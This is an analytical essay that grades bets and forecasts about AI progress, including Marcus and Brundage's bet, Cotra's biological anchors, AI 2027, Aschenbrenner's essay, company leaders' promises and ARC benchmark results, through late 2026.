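Marcus drew the tasks in his bet with Brundage from his earlier proposals for testing AGI, leaving out those that needed a body. AI would have to be able to:

- watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
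- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
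- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has actually done it. Ten entirely separate systems would not be enough, though some tailoring is allowed.

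Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to complete at least one of the three prize-winning ones, and possibly more. If the other seven were certain and the three were independent, each of the three would still need a probability of about 55% to give him the 91% chance of winning that his stake implies. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss would be about $16,000.

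Sceptics can also set terms that make their own bets hard to win. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the US economy would not be transformed by February 2029, and listed conditions that would all have to hold for him to win. Ten independent conditions that are each 95% likely would all hold only about 60% of the time. One of deBoer's conditions was that no official occupational category would lose half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, objects that a small category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 while little else changed. He gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

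In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, but a more neutral count at the end of 2025 was not much higher. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, thought then that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four of the ten. This agreed with Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four by then. It went against a small minority view on Manifold, where *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* in September 2025 showed a 28% chance of more than four.

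"Approximately zero" looks too low by December 2026, most clearly for the proof task. After Litt objected, Marcus and Brundage softened the task to translating 20 papers into machine-checkable form, all of them correctly. The papers must come from different fields and rely only on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That was far harder than translating an ordinary paper, but it doesn't show that AI can translate all 20 without a failure. The judges might also count the proof towards the scientific discovery task, if they accept mathematics as science and decide that people contributed little.

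Whether AI has met the coding task depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free". *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, "not perfectly, but better than most people expected". Few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug either. Marcus is probably still ahead, because even if the judges accept reading, coding and proofs, Brundage needs five more tasks in just over a year, and no AI-written novel or screenplay has yet had the reception he needs.

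### Musk's unanswered offers and the Turing test

Marcus had first proposed some of these tasks to Elon Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk's statement that AGI would arrive by 2029. Under the terms in Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2022), AI would have to do at least three of five tasks: understand a new novel, understand a new film, cook in a kitchen, write the 10,000 lines of code and translate the proofs. Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win, and by January 2025 they gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five before 2030.

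The same forecasters therefore backed Marcus against Brundage and opposed him on his offer to Musk. Four of the five tasks in the offer to Musk also appear in the Brundage bet. If an AI could do only three of the listed tasks (reading novels, writing the code and translating the proofs), Marcus would have lost his share of $500,000 had Musk accepted, but Brundage would still be five tasks short. The offer to Musk also had a later deadline, which helps Musk's side.

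In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not respond. Taylor rates Musk's prediction "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge, and AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet another $1 million and again got no response.

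Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts, because a million dollars is trivial to him and losing would be embarrassing. The offers are some evidence of Marcus's confidence, since such sums presumably matter to him, but if he expected Musk to ignore them, he risked less than he would in an actual bet.

The oldest open bet on AI is between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. In 2002 each staked $10,000 for charity, at even odds, on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Judges will interview each candidate for two hours, which makes the test much stricter than a casual chat. Kurzweil bet that a computer will pass, so he must have thought the chance was above 50% if the money mattered to him. In early 2025 the probability on the prediction market Manifold was 63%, so his forecast, which looked daring in 2002, had become moderately popular.

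### Who dissented and who won

The table gives the recorded consensus closest to each bet. For three bets, nobody seems to have measured the consensus when the bettors agreed on terms.

| Bet or offer | Dissenter | Consensus | Direction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | Kurzweil | None recorded | Bullish | Open until the end of 2029 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two takers, 2022 | The takers | Hypermind forecasts for MATH | Bullish | Takers won by concession in 2023 |
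| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | Alexander | Comments on his blog | Bullish | Alexander won in June 2025 |
| Marcus's offer to Musk, 2022 | Marcus | Metaculus | Sceptical | No bet; tasks due by 2029 |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | Caplan | None recorded until later; Manifold in 2025 | Sceptical | Open until January 2029; Barnett far ahead |
| Marcus's offer to Musk, 2024 | Musk | Surveyed AI researchers | Bullish | No bet; Marcus would have won |
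| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Brundage | Metaculus | Bullish | Open until the end of 2027; Marcus probably ahead |
| Caplan and Karnofsky, to 2044 | Karnofsky | None recorded | Bullish | Open |

Only two of these bets are settled, and bullish dissenters won both. Caplan's probable defeat would be a third bullish win, but hardly a separate one, because within weeks GPT-4 prompted Barnett to concede one bet and all but decided his bet with Caplan in his favour. That leaves about two independent results, and if each bet were a coin toss, the bullish side would win both one time in four. Including David Levy's chess bet would add a win for a sceptic, from 1978.

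## Essays and scenarios that expected faster progress

A bet shows what someone expected and roughly how confident they were, but rarely why. Since 2020, the best-known arguments for faster progress have appeared in long essays and scenarios that explain the reasoning. Nearly all of these arguments rely on the same mechanism, which is that AI systems become more capable as companies train them with more computing power and data.

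### Gwern on scaling

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. The increase in size did not bring the diminishing returns that many people had expected. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that the gains would continue, because networks trained with more data and computing power generalise better and acquire new abilities. Gwern admitted to being surprised by GPT-3 too.

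The argument includes no date or probability, so no formula can score it. As a claim about direction, it has held up very well. It was not yet the consensus 15 months later, when Hypermind's forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. Gwern later complained in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that people were dismissing the benefits of scale as too obvious for anyone to have doubted.

### Cotra's report on biological anchors

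Also in 2020, Cotra tried to use the same mechanism to predict when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". One anchor was the human brain, and another was all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which gave 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3 had needed about 10²³. She then forecast the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to find when it would reach the amount required.

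Cotra's median forecast was the early 2050s, earlier than both the Metaculus median at the time (about 2070) and the 2016 researcher survey (2061). Yet Alexander described the project as more "establishment" than "contrarian" in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and Yudkowsky criticised it for putting the date too late. Cotra expected faster progress than AI researchers in general, but slower progress than some people who worked on AI safety.

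Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and judged its date for transformative AI about twenty years too late. Transformative AI had not arrived, so he was comparing the date with newer forecasts. The model's inputs are easier to score. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If the gap to close is twelve orders of magnitude, as Alexander suggests, closing it would take about 22 years at the expected rate and under 12 at the measured one. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

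Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient a year, but they improved by 200% a year, which halves the computation needed for a given result every seven or eight months. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and had assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Her forecast would have been too slow even without that adjustment. She had warned readers that she had researched this input the least, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that many forecasters now expect.

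Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article suspected that social pressure had shaped both her original and revised dates, quoting her statement that the revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events. Alexander replied that hers was the only suitable study of algorithms at the time, so she had little freedom to choose a respectable answer. The commenter answered that the 2022 revision had changed about five other things, which suggests she had some freedom. A forecast that moves with colleagues' views adds less independent evidence, though outsiders can't establish whether hers did.

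If today's forecasts are any guide, Yudkowsky was right that 2053 was too late, but his reason has not held up. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make calculations about computing power irrelevant. Alexander thinks none has appeared, and the existing approach produced results sooner than expected.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, the month Steinhardt set up his benchmark contest, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imaginary history of the next five years. He described 2022, then what would follow from it in 2023, and so on. He used Cotra's cost trends but expected hardware and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she did, a correction that was in the right direction but too small.

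He expected people to pay for chatbots in 2022 and to find them entertaining but erratic. He predicted enormous hype in 2023, and enough revenue to repay the cost of training within about a year. The largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the United States and China would be using export controls to fight over chips. In 2025 companies would concentrate on making models "run longer" before answering, and in 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful but have no visible effect on world economic growth. Nobody seems to have recorded a consensus on these claims in 2021, but Hypermind's forecasters would presumably have found much of this far too fast.

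*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of claims that were entirely right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader spent about an hour grading them and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the claims are as vague as "the hype is building". Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so these results can't be compared with the hit rate he expected. He did not think the story as a whole was likely to come true.

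The grader found that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities. His worst technical miss was predicting that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, when in fact it got worse. He also expected AI systems to learn to act as agents by playing games such as Diplomacy, which he thought they would master in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, although its opponents did not know they were facing a machine. Later agents learned mainly from mathematics, coding and web research.

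Kokotajlo's largest error about social effects concerned propaganda. He imagined that by 2026 AI-driven persuasion and censorship would have split the internet into ideological territories, one with its own email client and payment system. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he told Collier (2026) that he was probably wrong about this, but thought covert influence might be going unnoticed. He attributed the accuracy of his dates partly to luck.

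### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a 165-page essay in June 2024 that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the most recent large survey, AI researchers had given a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and algorithms each to contribute half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow tenfold annually. This was very close to the 10.7-fold growth that Cotra had underestimated, but most of that trend was already visible by 2024. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep models from using abilities they already have.

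*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions on track by the middle of 2026. He predicted that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute would keep growing at the rate he projected, and that investment would accelerate towards a trillion dollars. Investment had exceeded his figures. Two predictions remain open: that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Two more, about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, are too distant to grade.

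The scorecard marks as wrong Aschenbrenner's prediction that freely available models would fall behind and secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. In mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind and much cheaper. A commenter objected that the leading companies still have an advantage, citing the money flowing into them, but a lead of a few months is much smaller than Aschenbrenner predicted.

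In March 2026, Jamie Harris graded Aschenbrenner's essay in *How did Leo do* (2026) and called its revenue forecast the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of the year, and the best figure at the time of grading was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion, which would make the forecast correct if their combined revenue counts.

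Political forecasts have done much worse. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true and eight about politics and the economy that had failed. The exact balance depends on which predictions he chose to count, but Kokotajlo's scenario shows the same pattern. A plausible reason is that computing power and investment follow fairly smooth trends that forecasters can extend, while a government's decision can depend on one election.

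### How fast reality has followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes it as a story with a choice of endings, with numerical forecasts in the appendices. In the story, computing power drives progress at first, but then a feedback loop takes over, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year.

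To grade the story, its authors calculate a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it

For example, the scenario has leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so this formula gives a pace of about 0.33.

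In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 65%, and a note added in July raised it to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. The table combines the February and August findings.

| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Slow |
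| $500 billion company by June 2025 | October 2025 | Slow |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Late-2025 estimate close to the one originally made for early 2025 | Slow |
| Growth in computing power | As forecast, except perhaps for the largest training run | Mostly on time |
| Length of coding tasks at 80% reliability | 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast | On time |
| Bioweapon abilities that worry the companies by late 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic raised their risk levels | On time |
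| Coding automation in early 2026 | Much as described | On time |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of US rivals | Zero to two months ahead | Wrong |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months on one index, possibly more | About right |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Wrong |
| Companies able to keep out major criminal hackers and rogue staff | Not yet | Wrong |

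Revenue was slightly higher than *AI 2027* forecast. Its largest numerical error was in how many people would name AI as an important issue, though its authors doubt that the survey they used was a good measure. It was broadly right that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and little used outside specialised work. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that the scenario also forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, by the middle of 2025. AI had passed that score by the end of the year.

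The authors graded their own predictions, and several of their choices changed the result. In February they averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI could do. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-Bench result, which would tend to raise the average even if nothing else had changed. Dropping old predictions may be reasonable, but the rise from 65% to 70–90% is partly a change in what they measured.

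The coding result for *AI 2027* depends on which forecast one uses. The graph its authors originally shared contained an error and showed faster progress than their model did. Measured against that graph, the pace was 0.66 instead of 1.04. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR study led them to conclude that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Replying to an outside review on Second Thoughts, they said the research speed-up prediction scored low mostly because of this mistaken starting point, not because of slow growth since.

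### The most likely date and the median date

The scenario follows the course of events its authors considered most likely, so it represents their *modal* forecast rather than their median. The most likely date is earlier than the median because advanced AI could hardly have arrived much sooner than 2027, but many things could delay it by years or decades.

This makes a large difference to the score. In April 2025 their model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, 44 months after publication, while the story reaches that point after 23 months. Progress at about 52% of the scenario's pace would therefore match the model. Lifland's own median was 2030, which implies about 37%. A grade of 65% means that progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than either forecast implied. Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

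The comparison assumes that the pace so far will continue, but the hardest part of the scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027, is still to come. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. None of the predictions graded so far tests whether AI can speed up its own development as much as the scenario assumes.

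Newspapers have confused the date in the scenario with the authors' forecasts. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 was the scenario's date, and the authors already expected autonomous coding to take longer when they published it. Their median forecasts did move later during 2025, though by much less than the article suggests. The medians then moved earlier in early 2026, and Kokotajlo's moved slightly earlier still in August.

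In August the authors also made their forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, the delay will no longer count against the forecasts. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong.

### What company leaders promised

Company leaders usually set closer deadlines than the essayists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In September, Taylor marked the first prediction false. Greenblatt agreed in an analysis for Redwood Research that autumn, although he thought AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers were adding to the company's software.

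Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, so it is hard to tell how late the forecast was. Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. If AI was writing 90% of the company's code by then, the forecast came true there 13 months after he made it, which is seven months late, and it would come true later still for the industry. Greenblatt also considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure. When AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, employees said it made them only 20–40% faster.

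Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. That was partly right. Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September, but general-purpose assistants struggled to find users. Because Altman wrote "might", the forecast can't be scored as a clear miss. His other forecasts are still open. He expects AGI before Donald Trump's current term ends in January 2029, and OpenAI's internal goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he has said the company may not meet it.

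Elon Musk has repeatedly pushed back his AI forecasts. In April 2024, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast for about the end of 2025. During 2025, Musk said that superintelligence might come that year and would otherwise come the next year "for sure". By August 2026, his date was the end of 2027. The three claims differ, but the first date was 20 months away when he gave it and the latest was 16 months away. The first forecast has failed by most people's standards, and it is at least a year late.

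The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 has not passed. Because the company gave few intermediate predictions, Greenblatt worked out what its forecast would require by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline. Research engineers would have to work 1.8 times as fast with AI by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and AI would have to automate almost all their work by December. Kokotajlo's best estimate in August was that AI made coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, which would put Anthropic roughly four months behind that schedule. The employees' own estimate in April was ahead of schedule, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

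Greenblatt will probably prove right to doubt Anthropic's forecast, but he was too cautious about the trend. He expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability at the end of 2026, and in May METR published a result slightly above that.

Todd's rule, that six months means six to 18, gives each of these promises up to three times as long as the leader said.

| Forecast | Made | Leader's deadline | Latest date under Todd's rule | Position in December 2026 |
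|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than any one person | April 2024 | End of 2025 | April 2029 | Missed; still possible under the rule |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | Partly true on time |
| Amodei: 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Missed; perhaps true at Anthropic by April 2026 |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Early 2031 | Open; probably behind |

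Only Amodei's forecast has reached its deadline under the rule, and it passes only if we count one company's code instead of everyone's. So the rule is consistent with the record but has hardly been tested. The rule also allows far more delay than the events in *AI 2027* have needed so far, since events moving at 65–90% of the story's pace take 1.1 to 1.5 times as long.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

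Cotra was known for expecting fast AI progress, and her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on almost every benchmark. In January 2026 she forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best result at that point was four hours and 49 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence she gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Several people whose views she respected told her that her forecasts for the year were probably a little too bullish.

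In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks, each longer than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she now expected AI to manage tasks of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, well above the range she had given a few weeks earlier.

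In August she checked ten other forecasts from January, in which she had given AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing each of five others. AI had clearly managed two of the likely tasks, including finishing a Pokémon game, and probably a third. It had arguably managed one of the unlikely ones, producing a publishable mathematics paper, but was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated in Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

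Cotra was too bullish in 2025, but lowering her 2026 forecasts to compensate would have made most of them less accurate. Her revised forecast of 100 hours may never be scored, because METR has too few long tasks to measure a time horizon that long.

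## Essays that expected slower progress or a wall

Sceptics have explained their reasoning in essays and interviews too, though they gave dates less often than the optimists did. Their claims need separate scores because they forecast different things. A *task claim* is that a particular task is beyond a given type of system, such as language models. A *wall claim* is that progress will stall. A *deadline claim* is only that AGI won't arrive by the date some enthusiast has given. (The roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue mainly that AI will spread slowly through the economy, which is another question again.)

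### Tasks that language models would supposedly never do

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed no text explains this. GPT-4 came out 14 months later and answered such questions easily.

LeCun's reason failed along with his example. A network trained to predict text can learn the fact about the table even if no sentence states it, because many sentences about trays, trolleys and spilled drinks make sense only if it is true. In a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he again listed understanding of the physical world among the things language models lack. This broader view is harder to dismiss, because answering a question about a table is much easier than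 clearing one, and household robots still struggle with the dishes.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published his test of GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and his colleague David Bender asked it absurd questions to see whether it would object. The forum user steeznson quotes two of them. The first was about the world record for walking across the English Channel, which GPT-3 gave as 18 hours and 33 minutes. The second was about when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 again answered as if the premise were true. Hofstadter concluded that there was a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the system's flashy surface.

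A LessWrong user called rictic soon found that GPT-3 could often spot nonsense if the instructions told it to answer such questions with "yo be real". Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that it was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Other people's tests gave this some support, because GPT-3 sometimes replied "yo be real" when they asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. The instruction also made the test easier by revealing that some questions would be nonsense. ChatGPT settled the matter that November by handling Hofstadter's examples without any warning. (The Channel question wasn't even nonsense. An asylum seeker had once walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.)

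Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) that AGI might come one day, but "cannot" come while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field, because such programs have "ineradicable defects". For example, they said a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They did not report testing the sentence on a chatbot, and readers who did soon found that chatbots could give the right meaning.

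Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on distorted versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with grammatical rules that depended on counting words. The models learned real English more easily. Chomsky and his co-authors had treated the question as settled, and this result goes against their claim, though an experiment on one small type of model can't settle it for all of them.

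Their deepest objection was that machine learning describes and predicts but does not explain. They argued that it can predict that a dropped apple will fall, but can't work out that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. This is difficult to test with apples, because a model can repeat what textbooks say about gravity, so a fairer test would use a world that no textbook describes.

Another problem with famous examples is that companies can train their next model to pass them. Jessica Taylor allowed for this in 2023, when she predicted that AI might solve one particular word puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later graded the forecast false and attributed the mistake to underestimating progress, especially from models that reason before answering.

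Scott Alexander described an earlier round of this argument in *My Bet*. In 2020 Marcus collected failures by GPT-2. For example, it continued "I grew up in Mykonos" with "I speak fluent Creole". Alexander complained that when a newer model fixed such errors, sceptics moved on to new ones. Some of the errors were also doubtful, since GPT-2 was marked wrong for saying that a speaker who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish.

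### Chollet and the ARC benchmark

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to build a test that nobody could pass by memorising. Each puzzle in his 2019 benchmark, ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but early language models scored close to zero.

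In a June 2024 interview, Chollet said that only experiment could show whether language models would solve ARC, but he doubted they would and thought existing methods had plateaued. He also said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

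Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it used much more computing power. Chollet accepted that this was a real change. He wrote in January 2025 that o3 had some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But he added that ARC was the simplest possible test of that ability, and that passing it was weak evidence of how close a system was to human intelligence.

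Whether Chollet was wrong depends on what counts as a language model. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, which earlier models did not do. Models without that ability still did poorly on the original ARC in March 2026, so he was right about the method he criticised.

The second version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, was harder, and o3 scored only about 3%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, so players must explore, guess the goal and plan. The first scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from its results page.

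| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Chollet had predicted in February that AI would master the new version in about a year, depending on how hard companies tried. That was a bullish forecast for a well-known sceptic, but AI took less than seven months.

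The last jump in the table is partly due to a change in test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The earlier models presumably took the test under standard conditions, so the comparable rise in the best score was from under 1% to about 63% within a few months.

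ARC Prize had also expected that AI would need far more moves than people do, even when it won. To set a human standard, it had tested about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but its best run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game.

These results are also the best available test of Chomsky's objection about explanation. The games were new, so Astra could not have read about them. It wrote logical rules for how objects interacted, in a shorthand it had invented, and used the rules to plan. In another set-up, it could run code and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This is hard to describe as prediction without any model of causes, though a defender of Chomsky could still say that it isn't understanding.

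ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Claims that progress would stall

The best-known wall claim is the title of Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 2022). Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind all the models above. In the text, Marcus wrote more cautiously that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He gave no date or measure of progress, so the claim has no formal score.

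Marcus gave two reasons for doubting that larger networks would keep improving in the ways that mattered. First, OpenAI's "scaling laws" showed that larger networks got better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. Second, recent studies of models larger than GPT-3, by DeepMind and others, had found that size helped less with truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense.

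Marcus's choice of reasoning was unlucky, because Minerva set a record on the MATH benchmark less than four months later. Minerva was a very large language model with extra training on mathematical text, so the method that Marcus thought was faltering had produced one of the biggest gains of the period.

Marcus's other main evidence was NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. In a 2021 contest, a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. Marcus suspected that neural networks did badly because they couldn't memorise a dungeon that kept changing. That was a sensible inference at the time, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are also new to the player, and neural networks now master them.

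Marcus has since described his claim more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and he has said elsewhere that his main point was that more training data alone would not stop models from inventing facts and reasoning badly. He stood by the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. The narrower claims may well be true, but they are compatible with very fast progress, and few people who read in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall would have expected AI to improve as much as it did over the next four years.

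People have made similar claims whenever progress seemed disappointing. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some people mistook this for a prediction of a general slowdown. OpenAI announced its o3 model about six weeks later.

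In August 2025 GPT-5 was only a little better than o3, and Marcus renewed his criticism in *The New York Times*. But o3 had been out for only four months. Compared with the original GPT-4, which was more than two years old, GPT-5 was a very large improvement, roughly in line with the existing trend. A claim that progress has hit a wall can look right or wrong depending on which earlier model is used for comparison, so anyone making that claim should name the model in advance.

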